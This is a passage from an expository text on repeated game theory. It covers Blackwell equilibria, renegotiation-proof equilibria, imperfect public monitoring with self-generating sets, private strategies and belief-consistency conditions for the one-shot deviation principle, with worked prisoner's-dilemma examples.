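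Keeping the lasting player indifferent does more harm when that player has to randomise on the agreed path to influence one-time opponents. A favourable outcome for that player must then lead to worse payoffs later, which reduces the agreement's value. Fudenberg and colleagues show that this can lower the lasting player's best equilibrium payoff even as δ approaches 1.

### Equilibria that work at every high discount factor

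These adjustments assume that the players know δ exactly. If Bob receives his compensation for choosing b as a single payment in the next period, the payment must be 1/δ, which is 1.11 at δ = 0.9 and 1.05 at δ = 0.95, so no single amount works at both. If he instead receives about 2.16 next period and gives up about 1.17 the period after, the discounted total is 1 at both values of δ. But at δ = 0.92 the total is 1.0007, so Bob would always choose b.

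Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, ask which equilibria avoid this dependence. They call a strategy profile a Blackwell equilibrium if, for some threshold below 1, it is an equilibrium whenever all players' discount factors are above that threshold, even if those factors differ. The name comes from a criterion that David Blackwell introduced in 1962 for single-person decisions. One reason to want such equilibria is that players may be unsure how long their relationship will last. Another is that a player may represent a group, such as a country or a firm, whose members are not equally patient.

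Most of the plans we have checked for the prisoner's dilemma meet this definition, including grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Tit-for-tat does not, even in games where it is subgame-perfect at one particular δ.

When players randomise, the definition is much more demanding. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that after every history, each player must get the same payoff in the current period from all the actions they might take. They call this myopic indifference. To see why, let x₁, x₂ and so on be the extra payoffs that Bob expects in later periods if he chooses b. He is indifferent if

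1 = δx₁ + δ²x₂ + δ³x₃ + …

This equation would have to hold throughout a range of values of δ. A power series that is constant throughout a range has no terms that vary with δ, so x₁, x₂ and the rest would all be zero, and the right side would be 0 instead of 1. No stream of later payoffs can therefore compensate Bob at every high δ, so he can randomise only if a and b give him the same payoff today.

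This rules out some punishments. The players must now use a modified minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player using only combinations of actions with myopic indifference. Cavounidis and colleagues illustrate it with a game that these payoffs fit:

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays M | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's payoff from Up** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ann's payoff from Down** | 0 | 3 | 1 |
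| **Bob's payoff** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Bob can hold Ann to 1/2, her ordinary minmax payoff, by choosing L and R with equal probability. But R gives him 1 more than L, so he is not myopically indifferent between them. He is indifferent between L and M. If he chooses L with probability 3/4 and M with probability 1/4, Ann gets 3/4 from either action, which is her modified minmax payoff. Without randomising, he can hold her only to 1.

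Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem with this higher floor. If the set of feasible payoffs above the floor has as many dimensions as there are players, a Blackwell equilibrium can produce any payoff in that set at every sufficiently high δ. They need the assumption about dimensions even for two players. The proof again uses three phases, but the players ignore which of the prescribed actions a punisher took. To show that the agreed path still works when players become more patient, they use a lemma that if all the continuation payoffs of a fixed payoff sequence lie between two bounds at one δ, they lie between the same bounds at every higher δ.

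The restriction becomes tighter as players learn less about each other's actions.

| What players observe | What they can play in a Blackwell equilibrium |
|---|---|
| All past actions | Any combination with myopic indifference |
| A shared noisy signal, with no public random device | In almost all games, only a stage-game equilibrium or a combination without randomisation |
| Separate signals that are independent once the actions are given | In the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, only the stage-game equilibrium on the path of play |

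With a shared signal, players can no longer ignore which of two equally good actions somebody took. The two actions usually make different signals likely, and later play must depend on the signal, or nobody would give up a gain today. The actions therefore lead to different futures, which cannot be equally good at every high δ.

When players receive separate, independent signals, non-trivial equilibria require them to be indifferent between different ways of continuing. This result assumes that every signal is possible after every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who consider only today's payoff cannot be indifferent, because defecting always gives them more.

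Some other games leave room for cooperation. Cavounidis and colleagues describe a game in which two players can be aggressive or peaceful. Each gets 4 if both are peaceful and 0 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, the aggressor gets 5 and the other gets 1. The stage game has an equilibrium in which each player is aggressive with probability 1/2. The players can therefore agree to be peaceful in odd periods, and in even periods to let their signals influence their choices while keeping each player's overall probability of aggression at 1/2. If the signals are 90% accurate, a player who is aggressive in an odd period will probably face aggression in the next. The aggressor gains 1 today and loses 5/2 − 7/6 = 4/3 next period, so the plan works when δ is at least 3/4. The paper gives a slightly higher threshold of 18/23.

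### When everybody would rather cancel the punishment

Grim trigger gives each player a reason to punish, but after one defection both players expect 1 per period when they could get 3 by returning to cooperation. If they can talk, they might agree to forget the defection, and the threat of punishment would not deter a player who expected this.

Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, illustrates the problem with a game that two players play twice.

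| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The plan is for both players to choose A in the first period, then B in the second if neither deviated and C if somebody did. Both choosing B and both choosing C are equilibria of the stage game. Without discounting, following the plan gives 4 + 3 = 7 and deviating in the first period gives 5 + 1 = 6, so the plan is subgame-perfect. But after a deviation, both players would prefer that they both choose B rather than C. If they can agree to do so, deviating in the first period gives 5 + 3 = 8, and the threat of C no longer supports cooperation.

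Cancelling a punishment is a joint deviation, so the one-shot check does not detect it. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, independently proposed an additional condition. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuation payoffs is strictly better for every player than another.

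For an automaton, this means listing the players' values in each state and comparing the states in pairs. In the running game at δ = 0.6, all four plans pass the one-shot check.

| Plan | Values for Ann and Bob in each state | Weakly renegotiation-proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | (3, 3), (1, 1) | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (3, 3), (2.2, 2.2) | No |
| Always defect | (1, 1) | Yes |
| Cooperate, with one period of penance | (3, 3), (1.4, 3.4), (3.4, 1.4) | Yes |

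Under the last plan, a player who deviates alone must cooperate for one period while the other defects, and then both return to cooperation. When Ann is being punished, her payoff is 4δ − 1 and Bob's is 4 − δ. Bob's payoff is more than the 3 he would get from cooperation, so he would not agree to cancel her punishment. Ann accepts the punishment if 4δ − 1 is at least 1, the most she can get today while Bob defects, so δ must be at least 1/2. She then has no reason to deviate from cooperation either.

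Eric van Damme analysed punishments of this kind in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). Farrell and Maskin write in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) that he corrected a claim in early versions of their work by showing that cooperation can survive renegotiation. In their version of the game, each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Penance works there whenever δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. In the running example, however, one period of penance requires more patience than grim trigger.

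Farrell and Maskin give a general test for two patient players, assuming they can observe each other's randomisation. Payoffs v₁ and v₂, both above the minmax payoffs, are weakly renegotiation-proof if each player can be punished by a combination of actions that meets two conditions. When player 1 is punished, player 1 must get less than v₁ even from the best deviation, and player 2 must get at least v₂ from carrying out the punishment. The same conditions apply to player 2's punishment, with the roles reversed. The conditions are also necessary if "less than" is weakened to "at most". Günther (2017), in *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, corrected a mistake in the proof, and the sufficient conditions remain valid.

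In the prisoner's dilemma, every payoff pair that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs passes this test, because the punisher can exploit the deviator. The test is more restrictive in markets. In Farrell and Maskin's example with two identical firms, each must get more than 1/9 of the joint monopoly profit if they choose quantities, and about 32% if they choose prices. The share is higher with prices because a punished firm can easily undercut a competitor that is making money from punishing it.

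In one game, only the stage-game equilibrium survives renegotiation. Two players choose stone, scissors or paper. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, and a tie gives both 0. To keep Ann's payoff low, Bob has to be unpredictable. If his most likely choice has probability q, Ann can win with probability q by choosing what beats it, while Bob cannot win with a probability above q, whatever she does. He therefore cannot profit from a punishment that would hurt her. The players get 1/3 each, although taking turns to win would give them about 1/2. Such games are exceptional. Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that when the players are patient, almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium that is efficient, meaning that no feasible alternative would make both players better off.

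Renegotiation can also make cooperation collapse periodically. Ray describes a lender who can require a borrower to use either a good project or a worse one. The threat of requiring the worse project next time deters default, and the lender has no reason to cancel it because the lender earns the same from both projects. With more periods left, the lender can safely lend more. But the worse project can absorb only a limited amount. Once next period's loan would exceed that limit, carrying out the threat would cost the lender money too, and both sides would agree to cancel it. Today's loan then falls back to its smallest size, and loans start growing again as the number of periods left increases further.

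Weak renegotiation-proofness compares only the continuations of a single plan, which is why permanent defection passes. Farrell and Maskin also define a strong version, which requires that no continuation of the plan give both players strictly less than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Permanent defection fails this test when the players are patient enough to use penance. The penance plan passes because, for each of its continuations, no feasible payoffs are better for both players. Some games have no equilibrium that meets the strong version.

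One could object that if players always ignored the past, no threat would work and no cooperation would survive. Farrell and Maskin take an intermediate position, in which history can determine which player a continuation favours but cannot commit both players to one they would jointly reject.

A different reply is that bargaining is part of the game. Suppose Ann has defected against grim trigger and proposes that they forget about it. If both expect Ann to do penance if Bob refuses, he gets 4 − δ by refusing and only 3 by accepting. So a proposal can fail even if it would make both players better off than permanent defection. Miller and Watson explicitly model the negotiation and what happens after a disagreement. In their theory, how much the players can achieve together depends on their relative bargaining power.

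## Noisy public signals of what players did

So far, punishments have begun when players saw somebody deviate. In many relationships, players see only a result that depends partly on luck. Members of a cartel, for example, may know the market price but not each other's output, and the price can fall either because somebody cheated or because demand was weak. If all players see the same noisy result, monitoring is called public but imperfect.

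Suppose Ann and Bob run a joint project. After each period, both see whether it went well (a good signal) or badly (a bad signal), but neither sees what the other did. The probability of a good signal is 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.5 if one defects and 0.2 if both defect.

If Ann could infer Bob's action from her own payoff, the noise would make no difference. Wolitzky (2024), in *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, therefore treats the payoffs in the stage game as expected payoffs. What a player actually receives depends only on that player's own action and the signal. These amounts fit the running game:

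| | Good signal | Bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4 | −6 |
| **Ann defects** | 9 | −1 |

If both cooperate, Ann's expected payoff is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−6) = 3, as before. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 5 whatever the signal. When Bob cooperates, it also raises the probability of a good signal by 0.4. A good signal is worth 10 more to her than a bad one, so this adds 4 to her expected payoff, and she still gains 1 by defecting.

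### Strategies that use only the public record

Subgame perfection is of little use here. A subgame must start at a point where everyone knows exactly what has happened, and Ann and Bob no longer know that after the first period. Levin (2006) points out in *Repeated Games II* that such games often have no subgames apart from the whole game, so subgame perfection might not rule out any Nash equilibria.

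Theorists usually avoid this problem by studying public strategies, which depend only on the public history, the list of signals so far. A perfect public equilibrium is a profile of public strategies that is a Nash equilibrium from every public history onward. If the signals reveal the actions exactly, perfect public equilibrium is the same as subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The one-shot check works because the players face a game of the same form after each public history. If Bob uses a public strategy, Ann has seen every past signal that his strategy depends on, so her own past actions don't help her predict what he will do, though they may help her infer what he did. She faces a one-player problem whose states are the public histories, and her action affects the probability of each next state. One of her best replies is always a public strategy, and the proof from Blackwell's argument still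 holds with expected payoffs.

A public strategy profile is a perfect public equilibrium if and only if no player gains by deviating at a single public history and then returning to their strategy. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) applies this form of the principle to a provider whose actions are hidden but whose audit results are public.

### Punishing bad luck

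Suppose Ann and Bob cooperate until the first bad signal and then defect forever. Let V be the value of cooperation, meaning each player's continuation payoff before any bad signal. Then

V = 3(1 − δ) + δ(0.9V + 0.1 × 1),

which gives

V = 1 + 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.9δ).

If Ann defects once, she gets

4(1 − δ) + δ(0.5V + 0.5 × 1).

This is no better than V if

0.4δ(V − 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

If Ann defects, a bad signal becomes more likely by 0.4, and a bad signal lowers her payoff from the next period onward by V − 1. Substituting for V gives the condition for her to cooperate, 0.8δ ≥ 1 − 0.9δ, so δ must be at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59. After a bad signal, nothing Ann does affects later play, so defecting is her best action.

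When the players see each other's actions, a δ of 1/3 is enough. Noise weakens the threat of punishment because a defector escapes it half the time, while a cooperator suffers it a tenth of the time. That alone would raise the threshold to 5/9 (about 0.56). The threshold rises further because cooperation breaks down after ten periods on average even if no one defects, so a defector has less to lose.

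Under this plan, punishment occurs even though nobody has deviated. Bob knows Ann's strategy, so when the first bad signal comes, he can be sure it was bad luck. But if the plan let him ignore it, Ann could defect without consequences. He punishes her because he expects her to defect from then on too.

The plan is worth less to more patient players. V falls from about 2.74 at δ = 0.6 to 1.18 at δ = 0.99, because permanent defection starts just as soon and patient players give more weight to the payoffs that follow it.

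Wolitzky describes a more tolerant version, in which a public random device decides after each bad signal whether to start the punishment. If it does so with probability π, defecting is unprofitable when

0.4πδ(V − 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

The best choice is the smallest π that satisfies this. A bad signal has probability 0.1 when both cooperate, a quarter of the 0.4 that a defection adds. The expected cost of punishment each period is therefore (1 − δ)/4, and

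V = 3(1 − δ) + δV − (1 − δ)/4,

so V = 2.75. At δ = 0.9, punishing about 16% of bad signals is enough.

Levin analyses another forgiving plan, in which players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. When players cooperate in the first period of the running game, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Smallest δ that passes | Value at δ = 0.7 | At δ = 0.9 | At δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
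| Defect forever after a bad signal | 0.59 | 2.62 | 2.05 | 1.18 |
| Follow the last signal | 0.67 | 2.73 | 2.51 | 2.36 |
| Defect forever after some bad signals | 0.59 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Price wars between firms can have the same cause. In a model by Edward Green and Robert Porter, which Levin summarises, firms restrict output until the price falls below a trigger level, then return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods. A lower trigger price makes price wars less frequent but cheating more tempting. Cheating is also less tempting when price wars last longer, but longer wars reduce profits more. The firms can't earn the full monopoly profit because price wars break out even when nobody cheats.

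### Checking a set of payoffs

A one-shot check needs little information about the future, only the continuation payoffs that follow each signal and some assurance that the players can deliver them. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, used this to develop the method of self-generating sets, which we have already applied with perfect monitoring. They had first used it to study optimal cartels, according to their 1986 working-paper version.

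Let W be a set of payoff pairs that Ann and Bob can promise each other from tomorrow onward. Write w(y) for the pair they promise after signal y, wᵢ(y) for player i's part of it, and P(y|a) for the probability of y when they take actions a. The actions a are enforceable on W if there are promises from W such that

(1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δ Σ P(y|a)wᵢ(y) ≥ (1 − δ)uᵢ(a′) + δ Σ P(y|a′)wᵢ(y)

for each player i and every a′ that differs from a only in i's action. The sums run over all signals. The left side is the payoff that a and the promises together generate for player i.

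B(W) is the set of payoff pairs that players can generate in this way with promises from W. As before, W is self-generating if it is contained in B(W). Levin compares the promises to rewards in a contract, except that no court enforces them, so they must themselves be equilibrium payoffs.

With perfect monitoring, Ali shows that the pairs (3, 3) and (1, 1) form a self-generating set in the running game if δ ≥ 1/3. With the noisy signal and δ = 0.9, we can use the two values from following the last signal, which are about 2.51 after a good signal and 1.97 after a bad one. With these as promises, mutual cooperation and mutual defection generate

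0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2.51 + 0.1 × 1.97) ≈ 2.51

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 2.51 + 0.8 × 1.97) ≈ 1.97.

A player who defects alone in the first case gets 2.42, and one who cooperates alone in the second gets 1.92. Neither gains, so the pairs (2.51, 2.51) and (1.97, 1.97) form a self-generating set.

Every payoff in a bounded self-generating set W is the payoff of some perfect public equilibrium. To prove this, take any v in W. Since W is self-generating, v is generated by some actions today and a promised continuation payoff w(y) in W for each signal y. The players take those actions today. After signal y, their continuation payoff should be w(y), which is also in W, so some actions and promises from W generate it too. Repeating this step gives an action for each player after every public history, and therefore a profile of public strategies.

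Next we have to show that the strategies give the players their promised payoffs. If we substitute each promise into the one before it, v becomes the expected discounted payoff from the first n periods plus δⁿ times the expected promise after those n periods. We need the promises to be bounded so that the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, which makes v equal to the payoff from the strategies.

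Without a bound on promised payoffs, players could keep postponing them forever. Suppose Ann and Bob always defect but promise each other a payoff of 2. With δ = 0.9, they can generate this by promising 2.11 tomorrow, generate that by promising 2.23 the day after, and so on. Each promise satisfies the inequality, but they only get 1 in every period.

The promised continuation payoffs equal the true ones, so the enforceability inequality is the same as the one-shot check. It holds at every public history, so no one-shot deviation is profitable. By the one-shot deviation principle, longer deviations aren't profitable either, and the strategies form a perfect public equilibrium.

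The converse is easier to prove. Let E be the set of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs. In any such equilibrium, the continuation payoffs after each signal are also in E, and no player gains by changing today's action. So E is contained in B(E), which means that E is self-generating. E is bounded because stage payoffs are, and by the theorem it contains every other bounded self-generating set. It follows that E = B(E).

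This resembles the Bellman equation, with sets of payoffs in place of values. The Bellman equation has only one bounded solution in a discounted problem, but B can leave several sets unchanged, of which E is the largest. Another is the set containing only (1, 1), because a promise that is the same after every signal can enforce only mutual defection.

### Finding the largest set

To find E, we can discard payoffs in rounds, as in the computer search for perfect monitoring. We start with the set F of all feasible payoffs and form B(F), B(B(F)) and so on. Adding promises to a set never removes any of the payoffs it generates. Since F contains E, B(F) contains B(E), which is E. The same holds in every later round, so no round discards an equilibrium payoff. Wolitzky notes that when the stage game has finitely many actions and signals, the payoffs that survive every round are exactly those in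 E.

The procedure is easy to follow in the noisy prisoner's dilemma if both players must always act alike and can randomise only through a public device. Their promises then lie in an interval from 1 to some upper limit h, which starts at 3. To enforce cooperation, a bad signal has to cost each player at least 2.5(1 − δ)/δ from the next period onward. If the interval is wide enough for that, the next upper limit is

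2.75(1 − δ) + δh.

At δ = 0.9, the upper limit on payoffs falls from 3 to 2.975, then to about 2.953, and approaches 2.75. At δ = 0.57, cooperation requires a bad signal to lower a player's continuation payoff by about 1.886. The interval of possible payoffs is 2 wide at first, about 1.893 after one round and about 1.831 after two. It is then too narrow for a drop of 1.886, so the third round rules out cooperation.

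The best plan here uses only the two ends of the interval, 2.75 and 1, which illustrates what Abreu and colleagues call the "bang-bang" property. The players never need an intermediate promise, because they can get the same expected payoff by using the random device to choose between the best and the worst.

When players may act differently, the sets are two-dimensional and their shapes soon become complicated. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (Karabegovic, 2024) gives a program for games with up to three actions per player and four signals. In a noisy prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.9, an exact version took about 64 hours to complete 17 rounds. A version that simplified the shapes, with some loss of accuracy, converged by the 44th round and took about 10 minutes. Even the exact version gives only an upper bound if it stops after finitely many rounds,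 since later rounds might discard more payoffs.

### When a signal cannot identify the deviator

The loss from full cooperation in the running game does not disappear as players become more patient. A bad signal is equally likely whichever player defects, so to deter both, it has to make both worse off. Together they must lose at least 5(1 − δ)/δ after a bad signal, which occurs with probability 0.1. Let S be the highest total payoff in any perfect public equilibrium in which neither player randomises. If that equilibrium starts with mutual cooperation,

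S ≤ 6(1 − δ) + δS − 0.5(1 − δ),

so S is at most 5.5, whatever δ is. Starting with any other actions gives the players at most 3 in total today, so it can't produce a higher S.

Randomising can help a little in some games. In a noisy prisoner's dilemma that Cavounidis and colleagues examine, it raises the best equal payoff for very patient players from 1 to about 1.04. In this game, a bad signal is much more likely when both players defect than when only one does, so a player who occasionally defects learns more about what the other did.

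A better remedy is a separate public signal for each player. Suppose Ann's signal is good with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.5 if she defects, and Bob's works the same way. In Wolitzky's scheme, a player whose signal is bad pays the other 1/0.4 = 2.5. Defecting gains Ann 1 but raises her expected payment from 0.25 to 1.25, so she has no reason to defect. The payments cancel out on average, and each player gets the full 3.

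Paying is a separate decision, so it needs its own check. If refusing leads to permanent defection, Ann pays as long as 2.5(1 − δ) ≤ 2δ, which means δ ≥ 5/9. Patient players can do without money, because later play can instead favour one player at the other's expense.

Levin gives a folk theorem for such games. Sufficiently patient players can achieve any payoffs strictly inside the set of feasible, individually rational ones, provided that this set has as many dimensions as there are players and the signals meet two conditions. First, the signals must make it possible to tell each player's actions apart. Second, for every pair of players, there must be some combination of actions at which the signals make it possible to tell one player's deviations from the other's. If each player has two actions, these conditions require at least three possible signals.

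More frequent play doesn't always help either, because it raises δ but players learn less from each shorter period. Wolitzky presents an example based on work by Abreu, Paul Milgrom and Pearce. If the signals are occasional bad events, such as accidents, and defection makes them sufficiently more common, the players can still cooperate when periods are very short. If the signals are occasional good events, such as large sales, no plan in which both players always act alike can sustain cooperation once periods are short enough. The players would have to punish each other after a period without a good event, and almost every period lacks one even when both cooperate.

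### Equilibria that use a player's own past actions

A player using a public strategy ignores what they know about their own past actions. In the running game, if Ann cooperated, a bad signal is five times as likely when Bob defected as when he cooperated (0.5 against 0.1). If she defected, it is only 1.6 times as likely (0.8 against 0.5). The same signal is therefore stronger evidence that Bob defected when Ann cooperated, but under a public strategy she has to respond the same way in both cases.

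If nobody randomises, requiring strategies to depend only on public signals rules out no equilibrium outcomes, because each player's strategy and the past signals determine what that player should have done. Wolitzky shows that any sequential equilibrium (a standard concept for games with hidden actions) without randomisation has the same outcomes as some perfect public equilibrium.

When players randomise, strategies that depend on their own past actions as well as the public signals can do better. *Private Strategy and Efficiency* (Obara 2000) constructs an equilibrium in such strategies for partnership games with two public signals and shows that it beats the best symmetric public one. *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara 2006) finds a similar improvement in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In that equilibrium, each player's strategy has two states, and a player's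 best strategy does not depend on which state the other is in.

Equilibria in private strategies can behave quite differently from public ones. With a public random device, more precise signals never remove a perfect public equilibrium payoff. Yet Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, give an example in which a less informative signal creates better outcomes for the players. They also show that last-period actions need not form an equilibrium of the stage game, whereas under public strategies they must.

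A search for self-generating sets can miss equilibria in which players' actions depend on their own past actions as well as the public signals. If Ann's next action depends on what she did today, Bob can't predict it from the signals alone, and the public history no longer determines the continuation payoffs each player expects.

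## Private signals and beliefs about the past

Public strategies kept the one-shot check simple because Ann and Bob saw the same record of signals. Now suppose each gets a private signal about what the other did. Ann knows her own actions and signals but not Bob's, so after the first period they no longer share a record of play.

As with noisy public signals, the whole game is the only subgame, so subgame perfection can't rule out empty threats. Instead, we have to judge each choice by what the player knows when making it. An information set is a group of histories that a player can't tell apart when it is time to move. At each information set, we give the player a belief, meaning a probability for each history in the group. Let μ(x|h) be the probability Ann assigns to history x at information set h, and let V(x,s) be her continuation payoff from x if she uses strategy s. Her strategy is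 sequentially rational if, at every h and for every other strategy s′,

Σ μ(x|h)V(x,s) ≥ Σ μ(x|h)V(x,s′),

where the sums run over the histories in h.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the usual standard for such games, has several definitions. According to *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026), they all require sequential rationality but differ in the beliefs they allow off the equilibrium path. *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* (Bonanno, 2010) distinguishes two versions of sequential rationality, one that lets a player change the current choice and any later ones, and one that lets the player change only the current choice. The two versions are equivalent if the one-shot deviation principle holds, and whether it holds depends on the beliefs.

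### A belief that changes for no reason

Suppose Bob chooses L or R, and Ann doesn't see which. She can stay out for a payoff of 0, or enter and then choose l or r.

| Ann's payoff | Bob chose L | Bob chose R |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 0 | 0 |
| **Enter, then l** | 1 | −1 |
| **Enter, then r** | −1 | 1 |

Bob's strategy is to choose L, and Ann initially believes that he chose L. She plans to stay out, and to choose r if she enters. But if she entered, she would believe that Bob had chosen R.

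This plan passes both one-shot checks. Entering and then following the plan lowers Ann's expected payoff from 0 to −1. Once she has entered, switching from r to l lowers it from 1 to −1, given what she then believes. But entering and choosing l would give her 1 instead of 0, so the plan is not even part of a Nash equilibrium.

The backward step fails here because Ann changes her belief about what Bob has done when she enters, even though she learns nothing about him by entering. Undoing the last departure means replacing l with r, which looks like a gain of 2 after she has entered but is a loss of 2 judged from the start. Applying Bayes' rule only on the path of play would not rule out this change in belief, because she never enters under her plan.

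More generally, let q be the probability Ann gives to L before entering, and q′ the probability she gives it afterwards. Her plan passes the checks if q ≥ 1/2 and q′ ≤ 1/2. Entering and choosing l is worth 2q − 1, so a bad plan passes whenever q > 1/2 and q′ ≤ 1/2. If her belief doesn't change, the plan passes only at q = 1/2, where every strategy is worth 0.

Changing beliefs can also leave a player with no sequentially rational plan. This example comes from Battigalli, Catonini and Manili's *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (2021). Ann can stop for 2 or continue, and if she continues, she can stop for 1 or continue again. Bob then chooses whether she gets 4 or 0. Ann initially gives the payoff of 4 a probability of 0.75, but would give it only 0.1 after continuing once, although Bob has not moved in between. At the start, continuing twice is worth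 3, so it is her best plan. After she has continued once, continuing again is worth only 0.4 and she would rather stop, so no plan is best at both points. The plan to stop at both opportunities still passes every one-shot check, because Ann prefers 1 to 0.4 at the second and, expecting to stop there, prefers 2 to 1 at the first.

### Conditions that restore the principle

Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1996), in *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, proved that the principle holds if beliefs satisfy pre-consistency. Perea (2002), in *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games*, showed that a weaker condition, updating consistency, is sufficient and necessary.

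The central requirement is that players apply Bayes' rule as they move from one of their own information sets to a later one. Let h′ be an information set of Ann's that comes after h, and let S(h′) be the set of Bob's strategies that allow play to reach h′. Write μ(s|h) for the probability she gives at h to Bob's strategy s, and μ(S(h′)|h) for the total probability she gives to the strategies in S(h′). If this total is positive, then for every s in S(h′)

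μ(s|h′) = μ(s|h)/μ(S(h′)|h).

Battigalli and colleagues call this form of the requirement forward consistency and credit Perea with proving that the principle holds under it. In the entry example, both of Bob's strategies allow Ann to enter, so the denominator is 1 and her belief must stay the same.

With this condition, what Ann expects today is the average of what she will expect tomorrow:

V(h,a) = (1 − δ)u(a) + δ Σ P(h′|h,a)V(h′).

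Here u(a) is her expected payoff today from action a, and P(h′|h,a) is the probability that a leads to the information set h′. If undoing a departure doesn't lower her payoff at any h′, it doesn't lower the average either, so the backward step works again. An information set with probability zero drops out of the sum, so the condition need not restrict beliefs there.

In Perea's theorem, consistent beliefs are "necessary" for the one-shot check to be reliable under all possible payoffs, with the strategies and beliefs held fixed. Inconsistent beliefs may do no harm under some payoffs, but even a small inconsistency makes the check fail under others. Suppose Ann's probability that Bob chose L falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when she enters. After entering, she can decline a bet and lose 0.1, or take it and get 1 if Bob chose L and −6 if he chose R. The bet's expected value is 0.3 under her first belief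 and −0.4 under her second. The plan to stay out, and to decline if she enters, passes the one-shot check at both decisions, although at the start she would expect to do better by planning to enter and bet.

The principle holds even when beliefs are wrong. If Bob chooses L but Ann believes throughout that he chose R, then "enter, then r" passes the checks and is the best plan given her beliefs, though it earns her −1. For an equilibrium, her beliefs must also agree with Bob's strategy wherever that strategy determines them.

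### Beliefs after a surprise

Bayes' rule does not determine what a player should believe after something happens that the player had thought impossible. The textbook *Sequential Games* calls the beliefs the player then forms "brand new".

Battigalli and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves. In their example, Ann chooses left or right while Bob chooses whether to quit, and she is certain he will quit. If he doesn't, she can either take a sure payoff (2 after left, 4 after right) or let Bob choose between two further actions, ℓ and r. Her payoffs from ℓ and r are then 5 and 0 after left, and 0 and 8 after right.

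Suppose Ann would expect r if she had gone left and ℓ if she had gone right, and so would take the sure payoff in both cases. No single belief about Bob justifies both choices, since the first requires a probability of at most 2/5 for ℓ and the second at least 1/2. As in the entry example, her own move affects what she believes about Bob. The one-shot principle still holds, because at the start she assigns each situation probability zero, and once she is in one of them, the other can't occur.

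Battigalli and colleagues define a stronger condition, standard consistency, under which the same information about Bob always leads Ann to the same belief about him, whatever she has done herself. Complete consistency is stronger still because it also rules out cycles, such as Ann thinking a more likely than b if she learns that Bob chose a or b, b more likely than c if she learns that he chose b or c, and c more likely than a if she learns that he chose c or a. Both conditions imply forward consistency, so the one-shot principle holds under all three.

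The three conditions also lead to the same predictions about behaviour under several versions of rationalizability, a theory that assumes players are rational and reason about each other's rationality. A player who follows a strategy never faces the situations that the strategy excludes, so her beliefs in those situations don't affect what she does. Battigalli and colleagues conclude that rational players don't need to know in advance how they would react to a surprise. This may not hold if the theorist also makes assumptions about what players would believe after particular surprises.

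After a deviation, players may also ask what the deviator intended. Battigalli and De Vito (2021) separate a player's plan from their behaviour, so that others can treat an unexpected action as a failure to carry out a good plan. In games where players move one at a time and see every move, they play the backward-induction strategies if they plan optimally, expect each other to follow their plans from now on, and fully believe this of one another. The one-shot check relies on a similar assumption, that everyone returns to the plan after a deviation.

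### What sequential equilibrium adds

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, has a much stricter consistency condition. It imagines that players tremble, taking every available action with at least a small probability. Every information set can then occur, so Bayes' rule always gives a belief. The equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of these beliefs as the trembles vanish. With two players, Ann's beliefs must satisfy

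μ(s|h) = lim νₙ(s)/νₙ(S(h)),

where each νₙ comes from a trembling version of Bob's strategy and gives every s a positive probability. Bayes' rule holds at each step of the sequence, and it survives in the limit whenever the denominator in the updating formula stays positive. Every sequential equilibrium therefore meets the condition for the one-shot principle.

An example from Merotto and Wolitzky shows that the converse fails. Three firms decide whether to invest. A firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 3/2, and a firm that doesn't invest earns 0. Firms A and B choose simultaneously, and firm C chooses after seeing only what B did. In equilibrium, all three invest. If C unexpectedly sees that B has not invested, whether C should still invest depends on what it believes A did, because investing earns C 1/2 if A has invested and −1/2 otherwise.

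Sequential equilibrium treats trembles as independent, so C learns nothing about A from B's mistake, and C invests. But C might instead suspect that a common shock kept both A and B from investing, and stay out. Either belief satisfies updating consistency, because each firm moves only once and has no earlier belief to update. The one-shot principle concerns how one player's beliefs fit together over time, while sequential equilibrium also restricts how a player explains others' mistakes.

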